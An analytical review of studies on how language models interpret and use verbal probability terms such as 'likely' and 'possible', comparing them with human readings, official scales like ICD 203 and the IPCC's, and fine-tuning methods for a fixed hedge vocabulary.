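On average, the models put the words in the same order as people, and they matched people almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The widest gap was on "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Some people placed the word near zero and others near 50, so few of them would choose 37. Kent had wanted to keep "possible" off his scale.

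The models also rated both positive and negative words higher than people did. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 for people and about 96 for the models, so the models rated these words roughly five points higher on average. The difference is nearer four points for "probable" and "improbable", and between one and two for "very likely" and "very unlikely". These differences are small compared with the disagreement among human readers, such as those in the Melbourne experiment on intelligence terms.

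Petridis and colleagues worry that a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" could think the risk is lower than the model estimates. They suspect the shift is larger for negative words, but the difference was only about two points and statistically borderline, and they call it suggestive. Some of the overall gap could also come from people using these words differently since 1990.

ICD 203's bands for "likely" (55–80%) and "unlikely" (20–45%) are symmetric around 50%, and so are the IPCC's. Because the models' numbers are higher, their averages for the two words come much closer to adding up to 100% than people's do. On this point, a model's usage would need to change less than its users' to fit either standard.

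Asking the models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent, but it also increased the differences between models, and their numbers were still too high. A few models gave badly wrong answers. In one trial, GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in its family, produced an explanation that ended in 90% for "impossible." GPT-OSS-20B gave 1% for "almost certain" because it had estimated the probability that someone would type the prompt.

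### From a number to a word and back

An assistant mostly has to turn estimates into words, rather than words into numbers. Petridis and colleagues tested both directions with a round trip. They gave a model a number, such as 85, and asked for the word or short phrase that best described it. In a separate query, they gave the model its own word and asked for a number. If the model described 85 as "very likely" and then rated "very likely" as 90, the error was 5 points. They drew 30 random numbers and repeated each trip five times, for 150 trips per model.

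Some care is needed in judging the scores. Two numbers picked at random between 0 and 100 are about 33 points apart on average, but that is too easy a standard. A model that ignored the question and always came back with 50 would have an average error of 25, so 25 is the score to beat. At the other end, no model with a limited vocabulary can score zero. If only *k* different numbers ever come back, then:

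lowest possible average error = 25 ÷ *k*

With five evenly spaced numbers, for example, each covers a range of 20 points, and the average distance from the middle of a range is 5 points. Any error above this minimum comes from using the words inconsistently or spacing them badly.

| Model | Average round-trip error | Floor for its vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
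| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 1.8 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-14B | 26.3 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 | 2.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 | 3.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 27.7 | 2.1 |

Twelve of the 19 models had an average error below 10 points. The four at the bottom of the table did worse than a model that always answers 50.

A model can do worse than a constant answer of 50 without answering at random. For example, a model that could only answer 0 or 100, but always picked the nearer of the two, would have an average error of 25. That is the same as for a constant 50, even though the model's answers depend on the question. To test whether each model did better than chance, the researchers shuffled its results 5,000 times, so that the returned numbers were no longer paired with the numbers that had produced them, and checked how often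 the shuffled pairs scored as well as the real ones. The real pairs were clearly better for Qwen-14B and GPT-5.4 nano. Llama3-8B was borderline, and only Mistral-7B's results were indistinguishable from chance. The paper's discussion section overstates this result by placing a small subset of models, including proprietary ones, at chance.

Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. The error was 4.6 for GPT-5, 9.0 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano. Among the Claude models, Sonnet had a slightly lower error than the larger Opus, but Haiku, the smallest, had a much higher error than both. A lexicon that works in a company's best model could therefore fail in the smaller, faster model that handles its simpler questions.

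The test also gives evidence of whether a model uses a word the same way each time. When given the same number repeatedly, GPT-5.4 nearly always chose the same word, while Gemma4 8B chose about three different words in five tries. An auditor could assume that GPT-5.4 uses "likely" consistently, at least when the model already has a number to put into words.

For the best models, a fixed lexicon wouldn't improve on these scores. Suppose a model followed ICD 203's seven bands perfectly and always read a term back as the middle of its band. Its average error for numbers between 1% and 99% would be about 4.7 points, because the bands for "likely" and "unlikely" are 25 points wide. GPT-5.5 does about as well with its own words. But a model can do well on the round trip while using words differently from its users. If it used "likely" for 95% and read it back as 95%, its score would be perfect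 and its users would be misled. Since the strongest models are already fairly self-consistent, the case for a lexicon has to rest on what users understand.

### Words in sentences

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, put 17 probability expressions into short statements, including Kent's "It is {} a military airfield." They asked models how probable the event was, given the statement, and compared the answers with a survey of 123 people. The paper came out in the journal *npj Complexity* in 2026, but it covers much older models: GPT-3.5, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2, and ERNIE-4.0, which the Chinese company Baidu trained mostly on Chinese text.

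GPT-3.5 differed from people on 11 of the 17 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. Ballon's *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, an account from the researchers' own institute, gives 13 of 17 for the published version. These totals count every difference a statistical test could detect, including small ones. GPT-3.5's median for "probable" was only five points from people's. GPT-4's median was 15 points away for "likely" and 10 points for "probable", "unlikely", "we doubt" and "little chance". It was the same as people's for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". GPT-3.5 was usually closer to people than GPT-4, although GPT-4 was the more capable model.

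Kejriwal (2026) wrote in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* that a model "might use" the word "likely" for an 80% probability, while a human reader takes it to mean about 65%. He offered this as an example, and it fits GPT-4's 15-point gap. Fortune's headline presented it as a fact about chatbots in general: "They mean 80% when they say 'likely' but humans hear 65%."

The experiment doesn't fully support the headline. GPT-4's reading differs from that of the four chatbots in the 2025 study of medical terms, which averaged 69% for "likely", within three points of lay people. The 65% doesn't hold for all people either, since the Melbourne readers averaged 73%. More importantly, Tang and colleagues measured how GPT-4 interpreted "likely" in somebody else's sentence, not how probable things are when GPT-4 itself calls them likely. Even if the 80% and the 65% were both right,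 both would fall within ICD 203's band for the word, so an assistant could follow the directive and still leave this gap.

Tang and colleagues also tested sentences about "he" or "she". The GPT models' answers varied less than with the neutral sentences, and for some expressions every answer was the same number. Kejriwal's article describes this as the effect of changing "he" to "she", but in the 2024 preprint no expression showed a clear difference between the two. Ballon attributes the change to the presence of either pronoun. Even that is uncertain, because the neutral sentences covered things like film festivals and crowded museums, while the gendered ones covered personal habits, such as taking the bus to work, which may produce more uniform answers.

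The results for Chinese are more useful to a company deciding whether one table can serve several languages. When the researchers translated the neutral sentences, the median for "highly likely" moved by 10 points in both GPT models. For "we doubt", it moved by 40 points in GPT-4 and 65 in GPT-3.5. These larger shifts look like a change of meaning, possibly because the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean to suspect that something is true. The Chinese results also varied by model. For "almost certain", ERNIE-4.0 differed from GPT-4 by 7.5 points and from GPT-3.5 by 11.5. The researchers surveyed people in English, so we can't tell from these figures which model is closest to Chinese readers.

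### Choosing a word for the data

Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 one task that resembles an analyst's job. The model saw 20 measurements, such as heights, and had to complete a sentence about the next one: its height "is almost certainly", "is likely to be", "is maybe", "is unlikely to be" or "is almost certainly not" below 99. In one version, 12 of the 20 heights were below 99, so the observed share was 60%. The researchers varied the numbers, the intervals and the list of words to make 360 questions, and scored the answers in four ways:

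- Pair-wise consistency requires opposite questions to get opposite words. If "below 99" is "likely", then "above 99" must be "unlikely".
- Monotonicity consistency requires the words to move in the right direction, or stay the same, as the interval widens or narrows.
- Empirical consistency requires the word's numerical range to contain the observed share.
- Empirical monotonicity consistency requires the word to change between neighbouring intervals only when the correct word changes, and in the same direction.

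GPT-4 beat random choice on all four measures. Its score on the second was nearly perfect, but only because it often gave the same word for every interval, and an unchanging answer never moves in the wrong direction. Its score was much lower on the fourth, which doesn't reward this. Telling it to compute the probability first clearly improved its score only on the third.

The researchers scored the third measure harshly, though. The prompt listed the words in order but didn't give their ranges, and the researchers counted anything from 41% to 61% as "maybe". An analyst following ICD 203 would call a 60% chance "likely", and so would many ordinary people, but GPT-4 would be marked wrong for it. Some of its errors therefore show only that it didn't guess the researchers' ranges, which a company with a lexicon would give the model. The other measures don't depend on exact boundaries in the same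 way, and GPT-4's trouble with the fourth suggests that it was often insensitive to changes in the data.

### When the model has an opinion

A model can also attach different numbers to the same word depending on whether it treats the statement as true. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly et al., 2024) tested ten models, the newest of them GPT-4o. The models read sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and estimated how probable *Sonia* thought it was. At first, the statements were all about things nobody could check, like how many pets somebody's boss has. The researchers scored each answer by the share of a group of 94 people who had given the same figure, to the nearest five percentage points. Seven of the ten models scored higher than the average person, partly because their answers clustered around the most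 popular figures, which the score rewards. The results still show that the models could apply the words' common meanings.

Then the researchers used general-knowledge statements, half of them true and half false. The speaker used the same words in both cases, so whether the statement was true should not have affected the number. But the six best models gave the same phrase a number about 7 points lower, on average, when the statement was false. For "possible" the gap reached 49.5 points. The gap was much smaller for people. On a second set of 400 statements, nine of the ten models also gave lower numbers when the statement was false, by between 6 and 17 points.

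The effect can reach a user through an ordinary summary. In June 2024, the researchers asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought something "probable". When the claim was that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. When the claim was that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". Many people would welcome the second headline, but a reader who wants to know what a report's authors concluded needs their estimate, not the model's. This matters more with a fixed lexicon. If a source puts an event at 76% and the model's own belief adds 7 points, "likely" becomes "very likely" under ICD 203.

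It is unclear whether newer models still do this. Petridis and colleagues tested models up to two generations newer, but they removed the speaker and the statement to isolate the meaning of the word. Tang and colleagues asked what probability "you think" an event has, which invites the same confusion. Some of the differences they found may reflect the models' estimates about film festivals and Spanish summers rather than how they interpret "probable".

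In all these experiments, the model is given a word, a number or a set of data. When a user asks an assistant a question, the assistant has to estimate how sure it is of its own answer before it can choose a word, and the round-trip score doesn't measure that first step. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, built a table of what people mean by 115 expressions and used it to turn models' hedges about their own answers into numbers. In seven of eight combinations of model and test, the numbers distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance. In the eighth, GPT-4o on a set of mathematics problems, they did worse than chance.

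## Do a model's words track its own confidence?

DeepSeek-V3.1, a language model, correctly answered that looking into sunlight can set off a sneeze, but added that it was "not completely confident". It gave the same answer in all five further attempts. The same model said it was "fairly confident" about the illness of a man with stomach pain and swollen feet, and named an autoimmune process as the "most likely" cause. That diagnosis was wrong. Its five further attempts split between three causes, and only one chose the autoimmune process.

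These two cases aren't typical, because Duan and colleagues picked them to show where their method of reading hedges fails. But the model hedged the answer it never changed and sounded more confident in the one it mostly abandoned. A table defining "likely" as 55–80% wouldn't help much if a model did this regularly.

### Counting contradictions

Researchers measure how well a model's words track its confidence with the faithfulness score, which compares how certain an answer sounds (its decisiveness) with how often the model repeats it when asked again (its intrinsic confidence). The score is one minus the gap between the two. Suppose a model states flatly that a novel came out in 1962, and of 20 further answers, 8 agree and 12 contradict it. (An answer that doesn't settle the matter would count as half a contradiction.) The decisiveness is 1.0 and the intrinsic confidence is 0.4, so the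 score is 0.4. If the model had written that the odds of 1962 were about even, which has a decisiveness of roughly 0.55, the gap would be 0.15 and the score 0.85.

Another language model usually judges how certain a sentence sounds, and this is the weak point, since its ratings have to match what people hear. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested several judges on 300 hedged answers. The scoring method Yona and colleagues used in 2024 had a correlation of only 0.21 with people's ratings of the same hedges, while the best new method reached 0.67 (1 would be a perfect match). Liu and Cohan later checked that new method on 1,760 sentences. It rated "likely" at 0.71 on average, compared with a median of 0.70 from people, and "almost certain" at 0.93, compared with 0.95.

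The 2024 experiments found that models convey their uncertainty poorly, though the low correlation makes the direction of that finding more trustworthy than its size. Using the better judge, Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions and also found that the models largely failed to match their wording to their confidence. Asking the models to express uncertainty helped only a little, and some methods for matching confidence to accuracy made the mismatch worse.

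A simple average of faithfulness scores would be misleadingly high for a model that has high intrinsic confidence in nearly all its answers and always sounds certain. Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten groups by intrinsic confidence, average the scores within each group, and then average the ten results to get a measure called cMFG. A model that never hedges scores from about 0.05 in the least confident group to about 0.95 in the most confident, so its cMFG is 0.5.

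Liu and Cohan describe 0.5 as the cMFG when decisiveness has no relation to confidence, which is right for a model that never hedges but too low for one that always hedges. Suppose a model puts "probably", which readers take as about 0.7, in front of every answer. If its confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their average distance from 0.7 is 0.29, so its cMFG is 0.71, even though its wording doesn't show which answers it is sure of. A higher cMFG can therefore come from more hedging as well as from better-placed hedging.

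### Private meanings

All these scores assume that the model uses "likely" the way people do. It might use the word differently but still consistently. If a model always used "perhaps" for answers it would repeat nine times out of ten, anyone who knew this could rely on the word. A company could even publish a lexicon based on the model's own usage.

Liu and Cohan tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They told each model to answer briefly, with at most one hedge per sentence, and then calculated a figure for each hedge:

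marker internal confidence = the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences where it uses that hedge

They also counted the absence of a hedge as a marker, and left out any hedge that a model used fewer than ten times on a set of questions. These are some of the results for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. SimpleQA has short, difficult factual questions, PopQA has questions about often obscure people and works, HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if an answer contains made-up information, and SciQ has science exam questions.

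| Hedge | SimpleQA | PopQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

When the model says "likely", its confidence is 57% on the difficult factual questions and 96% on the science exam. Under ICD 203, 57% is "likely" and 96% is "almost certain". The model is even more confident when it says "possibly" on the exam than when it says "probably" anywhere else in the table. For example, it answered on the exam that the gas in fizzy drinks is "likely" carbon dioxide, and it gave that answer every time.

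The model's confidence depends more on the subject here than on the hedge it uses. On SimpleQA, its average confidence differs by at most 11 points between the four hedges, and is higher for "might" than for "likely". If a model chose its hedges at random, the average for each would be close to its average confidence on that set of questions, and the columns would look much like those for SimpleQA and SciQ. On HaluEval, though, the model clearly separated "probably" from "possibly".

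To measure the drift, Liu and Cohan calculated the model's average confidence for each hedge on half of the data, then compared it with the model's confidence in new sentences containing that hedge. The typical error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model, when the new sentences came from the same set of questions. It was between 0.12 and 0.29 when they came from a different set.

They also checked whether each model kept its hedges in the same order from one set of questions to the next. In the table below, 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation.

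| Model | Error, same questions | Error, different questions | Agreement on order | The same, without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
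| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

GPT-5's error of 0.26 on new subjects is about the width of ICD 203's widest bands. An error that large would move a claim from the middle of "likely" to "very likely" or "unlikely".

Most of these models can be relied on to distinguish "it is" from "it may be", but not "probably" from "possibly", and a lexicon of seven terms needs those finer distinctions. Eleven of the 13 models scored 0.68 or more for the stability of their hedge order, but most of that stability comes from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the agreement fell for 11 of the 13 models, often to below 0.4.

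A model can even be less confident in its unhedged statements than in its hedged ones. On the science exam, GPT-5's unhedged statements had an average intrinsic confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.81 for sentences with "most likely".

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, but that doesn't necessarily mean its words track its confidence. Its hedges all had nearly the same average confidence within each set of questions, and a model that gives the same answer almost every time will have small errors whatever words it uses. Liu and Cohan point out that confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each task, but a few outliers are enough to produce a range that wide.

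The results are slightly better for a shorter lexicon. When Liu and Cohan plotted the averages for all of a model's hedges, the larger models' averages formed several clusters of similar size, while the smaller models' averages tended to form one main cluster. The larger models may distinguish a few rough levels of confidence, but they didn't separate individual hedges any better than the smaller models did.

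For several models, the model's average confidence when it used a given hedge was also higher on question sets where it was more accurate. Students in Wallsten's experiments similarly gave "possible" a higher number when the event was common. If users know which subjects are easy for an assistant, their interpretation of a hedge might shift in the same direction as the model's use of it, partly correcting for the difference. But this is unreliable, since users often can't tell which questions are easy for a machine.

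### Conditions that may have made the models look worse

The instructions may have caused some of the unnecessary hedges. Liu and Cohan say they told the models to hedge when uncertain, but the prompt they print tells the model to convey uncertainty "by precisely hedging your answer" and to provide only its "hedged answer". A model that follows this literally will write that fizzy drinks "likely" contain carbon dioxide. The largest mismatches with human readings came from hedges on answers the model was sure of, which is where this instruction would do the most damage. A company that adopted a lexicon could avoid this by letting the assistant state answers it is sure of without hedging, as ODNI and the IPCC do.

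Liu and Cohan also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, or set it to the minimum where they couldn't, because they wanted to study the wording of answers rather than problem-solving. But many people now use assistants that reason before they answer, and there is evidence that reasoning improves hedging.

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 the same questions with almost no reasoning and with about 1,000 extra tokens of reasoning (a token is a short piece of text, often a word). With more reasoning, its hedges matched its accuracy substantially better. This result alone doesn't show whether they also matched its intrinsic confidence better.

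### Telling a model that it knows itself

Liu and colleagues proposed a remedy called metacognitive prompting, in which one language model writes instructions that encourage another to reflect on its confidence and express it in words. The instructions go into the second model's system prompt, so the method needs no training. It raised faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred its answers 83% of the time over those produced by simply asking the model to express uncertainty.

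Liu and Cohan tried a short version of the method on four of their models. They added an opening to their original prompt that described the model as having "high metacognitive sensitivity" and excellent awareness of its own confidence. If the method taught models to choose their words more carefully, the hedges' average confidence levels should have moved further apart, but in all four models they moved closer together. The standard deviation of the averages divided by their mean fell from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

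One possible explanation is the way cMFG is calculated. If the prompt mainly makes a model hedge more often, its wording will match its confidence more closely on average, and its cMFG will rise. But the model will use the same hedges for answers it is sure of and answers it isn't, which brings the averages for the two groups closer together. Liu and Cohan describe the result as a decoupling between the model's wording and its internal confidence, but they didn't test this explanation. Researchers could test it by comparing the prompted model with one that adds "probably" to every answer.

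For a fixed vocabulary, how far apart the words are matters more than the average score, because users who read "likely" in one answer and "very likely" in the next will assume the second claim is stronger.

### GPT-4o's "very likely"

The most alarming figures on this subject come from Duan and colleagues. Instead of sampling, they fit a number to each phrase from the model's record of right and wrong answers, using a method called VOCAL. The model answers questions and lists the uncertainty phrases it used. An answer's confidence, *c*, is the average of the numbers for its phrases, and the method adjusts these numbers to make the following penalty as small as possible over all the answers:

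penalty = −log(*c*) if the answer is right, −log(1 − *c*) if it is wrong

These are some of the numbers it gave GPT-4o's phrases on the science exam questions, next to the average number that people give them.

| Phrase | Fitted to GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 1.000 | 0.920 |
| I think | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| almost certain | 0.677 | 0.920 |
| very likely | 0.355 | 0.853 |
| likely | 0.000 | 0.655 |

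Taken at face value, these numbers would mean that GPT-4o is right twice as often after "I think" as after "very likely", and never right after "likely". Whether to believe this depends on how many times it used each phrase, which Duan and colleagues don't report. The frequencies in their table of 115 expressions count the people who rated each phrase. If GPT-4o used "likely" in a single answer and that answer was wrong, the penalty alone would reduce the number for "likely" to 0.

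The counts seem to have been small. Eight phrases share the value 0.355, including "because" and "can", which hardly express uncertainty. Every number in GPT-4o's table is a multiple of 1/31, and every number in GPT-3.5's table for the same questions is a multiple of 1/25. Ranks or very small counts would produce such coarsely spaced values, but numbers fitted freely to hundreds of answers probably would not.

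On medical exam questions, GPT-3.5's "likely" got a value of 0.997, "highly likely" 0.008, and "not definite" 0.999. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that rare phrases get unstable values, and they add a second penalty that pulls similarly worded phrases together. Given these results, the penalty's effect must have been weak. The individual values are too unstable to show that GPT-4o's "very likely" means "uncertain".

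The overall test of the method is sounder because it doesn't depend on any one phrase. Duan and colleagues fitted the numbers on 300 questions from each set and tested them on 1,000 others. They measured how often a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 41% with the table of human meanings and about 60% with the fitted numbers. So GPT-4o's hedges contained some information about its mistakes that a reader using the ordinary meanings would have missed.

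They also fitted the numbers to one model's answers and applied them to another's, and the scores stayed between 60% and 72%. Models seem to hedge in some similar ways, which would make it easier for several companies to share a table.

### Hedges that people have rated

Tao and colleagues also compared hedges with the facts, but they interpreted the hedges as people do. They had four models write 40,000 sentences at five levels of confidence, then paid people online to rate how confident a sample of 10,000 sounded, from 0 to 100. They trained a small program to predict these ratings, and its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 17 for GPT-5 using the 2024 instructions for judging decisiveness.

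The ratings vary less than real readers' interpretations would. Tao and colleagues kept only ratings close to the average for the confidence level each sentence was meant to express, then dropped sentences with fewer than three ratings left. This reduced the ratings from 50,000 to 12,762 and the sentences from 10,000 to 1,622. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, but others were probably honest disagreement about what a hedge means. Tao and colleagues say that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

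They used the program to compare how confident models' SimpleQA answers sounded with how often the answers were right. They left out refusals, grouped the remaining answers by how confident each one sounded, and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. They did this once with a plain question and once with an added instruction to hedge when uncertain.

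| Model | Gap, plain question | Gap, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 0.50 |

A single instruction made a large difference for most models. For Claude Sonnet 4, it also raised the chance that a right answer sounded more confident than a wrong one from 62% to 82%. For GPT-5, that chance went from 50% to 53%, so its hedges were almost no help in judging which answers to trust, with or without the instruction.

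Tao and colleagues conclude that models are aware of their uncertainty but need prompting to express it. Liu and colleagues found that such instructions barely help, which seems to conflict with this, but the two teams measured different things. Tao's team compared wording with accuracy, and the models were wrong about most of SimpleQA's questions, so almost any extra hedging would have brought the two closer. Liu's team compared wording with intrinsic confidence, which can be high even when the answer is wrong, because a model can repeat a wrong answer every time. Claude Sonnet 4's improved ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is better evidence for Tao's conclusion, because hedging every answer equally wouldn't produce it.

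### A model with the table in front of it

None of these experiments directly tested the proposal's central empirical claim, that an assistant can keep to a published table such as the IPCC's or ICD 203's. Liu and Cohan asked for precise hedging but defined no words. Duan and colleagues listed phrases in the prompt but gave no numbers for them. Liu and colleagues mention work by Kumar and others (2024) that comes closer. It had models express confidence through set categories of phrases, but covered only multiple-choice questions.

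Both sides can use the existing results. Supporters of a standard vocabulary can say that hedges change meaning from subject to subject because nobody has defined them for the models. Critics can say that most of the models barely distinguish between hedges, and that definitions don't help a model that can't identify its unreliable answers.

A direct test wouldn't be hard to design, and a fixed vocabulary makes part of the measurement easier. With ICD 203's table in the prompt, researchers wouldn't need a judge to rate how certain "likely" sounds, because the table defines it as 55% to 80%. They would only need to check whether the model's intrinsic confidence fell in that range when it used the word, and count any hedges that weren't in the table.

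Twenty sampled answers give only a rough estimate of a model's confidence. If a model would repeat a claim 87.5% of the time, the middle of the "very likely" band, an estimate from twenty answers would fall outside the band about one time in six. So even a model that followed the standard vocabulary perfectly would appear to break it fairly often. Researchers could draw more samples, or compare the model's score with the score a perfectly compliant model would get from the same number of samples.

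Researchers would also need to check whether a model is following the table or its own habits, since a model that already uses "likely" for 70% would seem to follow ICD 203 even if it hadn't been given it. They could ask the model the same questions under each of the two official tables and see whether its wording changed. Only ICD 203 allows "very likely" at 85%, so a model that used the phrase for 85% under both tables would be following its habits.

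## Can training tie a model to a fixed table of words?

An assistant given a table in its prompt has to follow it despite the habits it learned from ordinary text. Training could change those habits. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) tried this with a table of nine hedges, using a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT). The table isn't one of the official ones, but a company could replace it with another.

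### From ten answers to one word

The model produces its own training material. The researchers put a question to it ten times and treat each of the ten answers in the same way:

1. They compare the answer with the other nine and count how many don't contradict it. That share is the model's intrinsic confidence in the answer.
2. They look up the share in a table and take the hedge beside it.
3. They add the hedge to the answer. Either a second model weaves it into the sentence ("It is very likely that Woody Allen directed it") or a stock phrase goes at the end ("It is very likely").

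They did this for 5,654 PopQA questions, balanced the examples across confidence levels, and fine-tuned the model on the result. The method didn't require knowing the right answers. Generating the data took 15 hours and each fine-tuning run took about two and a half, on a single specialised chip.

The ranges in the table come from a 2022 meta-analysis of how people read 35 such expressions. The last column follows from having nine answers to compare and isn't in the paper.

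| Share of other answers that agree | Hedge | Agreeing answers out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | impossible | 0 |
| 10–20% | almost impossible | 1 |
| 20–30% | unlikely | 2 |
| 30–40% | somewhat doubtful | 3 |
| 40–55% | possible | 4 |
| 55–70% | likely | 5 or 6 |
| 70–80% | quite likely | 7 |
| 80–90% | very likely | 8 |
| 90–100% | certain | 9 |

If a model is asked ten times who wrote a play and names Smith seven times, Jones twice and Brown once, each Smith answer matches six of the other nine (67%) and is labeled "likely". Each Jones answer matches one and is labeled "almost impossible". The Brown answer matches none, so the model learns to write that it is "impossible" that Brown wrote the play. Each answer is left out of its own count because otherwise the Brown answer would count as agreeing with itself.

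### What the training changed

The researchers tuned three open models, all small by current standards, and scored them with cMFG, the faithfulness score averaged over levels of confidence. These are the results on PopQA questions they kept out of training.

| Model | Untrained, plain question | Untrained, told to hedge | FUT, hedge woven in | FUT, hedge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
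| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

The 13B model did about as well on two other sets of general-knowledge questions, Natural Questions (0.76) and TriviaQA (0.77). The tuned models hedge without being told to, and they keep to the list. One of the nine hedges appears in 99% of the 13B model's PopQA answers when the hedge is woven in, and in all of them when it is placed at the end.

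The result most directly relevant to a fixed vocabulary comes from a side experiment, in which the researchers trained the 13B model again with a different set of nine hedges, from "highly improbable" through "maybe" to "definite". It scored 0.80, slightly better than with the original list, as did a version trained on a random mixture of both lists. So the model hadn't simply fallen back on words it already used that way, and a company could probably teach whichever list it chose.

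GPT-5 judged how certain each answer sounded, using instructions that contained the same table the researchers had used for training. For the second list, they changed the instructions to match. The score therefore measures whether a model follows its table, which is the right test here, but not whether a reader would take "quite likely" to mean 70–80%.

The 0.78 may also be less impressive than it looks, because a model can score above 0.7 by putting the same hedge on every answer. The researchers built a version that gives a number instead of a word, using a small added component that reads the model's internal state. On PopQA it never gave a figure above 80% and gave one below 10% less than 1% of the time, yet it had the best score of all, 0.81. The worded versions do use both ends of the scale, so they aren't just staying near the middle, but Eikema and colleagues don't report how often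 a hedge lands in its own band, which would be more informative.

### "It is impossible that"

About a third of the 13B model's woven PopQA answers call something "impossible", and another fifth call it "almost impossible". Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the tuned model replies that it is unlikely that Bryan Elsley did. By the table, this reports the model's confidence correctly. But a person who asks who directed a film wants a name or, as OpenAI's rules suggest, an "I don't know". A company that trained on such a table would need to add a way for the model to decline to answer.

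Putting the hedge first may make this worse. A model might name the right director in 40% of its attempts and scatter the other 60% over sixty names, nearly all of them labeled "impossible" in the training data. If it has learned this faithfully and always writes the most likely next word, it will open with "It is impossible that" and then have to supply one of the sixty, even though it had a reasonable guess. With the hedge at the end, the model picks the name before the hedge. But hedge placement can't be the main cause, because 48% of the answers with the hedge at the end also fall in the bottom two bands. The main cause is that the model has learned little about obscure films.

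The researchers report that accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points compared with the untrained model answering a plain question. The untrained model was more accurate when told to hedge, and compared with that, the loss is 1.8 to 6.9 points. The scoring is also generous because it counts any answer containing the correct name as right, even "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed it" when he did direct it.

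### Nine answers are a small sample

Suppose the model would agree with an answer 70% of the time in the long run, and the researchers ask it nine more times. The standard error of their estimate is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 9), or about 0.15, as wide as the widest band in the table. The chance of each word entering the training data can be calculated exactly.

| Hedge | True agreement 70% | True agreement 85% |
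|---|---|---|
| certain | 4% | 23% |
| very likely | 16% | 37% |
| quite likely | 27% | 26% |
| likely | 44% | 14% |
| possible | 7% | under 1% |
| somewhat doubtful or lower | 3% | under 1% |

An answer at 70% should be labeled "likely", but it gets that label less than half the time. An answer that the model would contradict in 15 out of 100 attempts is labeled "certain" in the training data nearly a quarter of the time.

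Some of this noise averages out over thousands of training examples. In both columns the correct word is still the most common one, so a model that always writes its likeliest word should usually get it right. But assistants generally choose their words with some randomness, which brings the spread back. Eikema and colleagues print five sampled replies to a question about who directed the film *Anything Else*. Four name Woody Allen, and say that this is "certain", "very likely", "very likely" and "quite likely". Noisy labels would teach this kind of spread, though a single example can't show that they caused it. The Air Force intelligence staff complained of the same problem, identical inputs producing different outputs.

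Wider bands make it easier to assign the right word. Under ICD 203, five, six or seven agreeing answers out of nine all count as "likely", so an answer with a true rate of 70% would get the right word 71% of the time. But with nine comparisons, only four of the directive's seven terms would appear in the training data. No count out of nine falls between 45% and 55%, so "roughly even chance" would never appear, and neither would the terms for the narrow bands at either end. Unanimous answers would come out at 100%, for which the directive has no word.

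The IPCC's "virtually certain" would require far more answers. To be 95% confident that an answer's true rate is at least 99%, the researchers would need about 300 further answers, all agreeing with it. Comparing every answer with every other takes 90 comparisons per question for ten answers and about 90,000 for 301. A company might pay for that many comparisons on a few thousand medical questions. FUT avoids the cost by letting "certain" start just above 90%, a much weaker claim than either official scale would allow.

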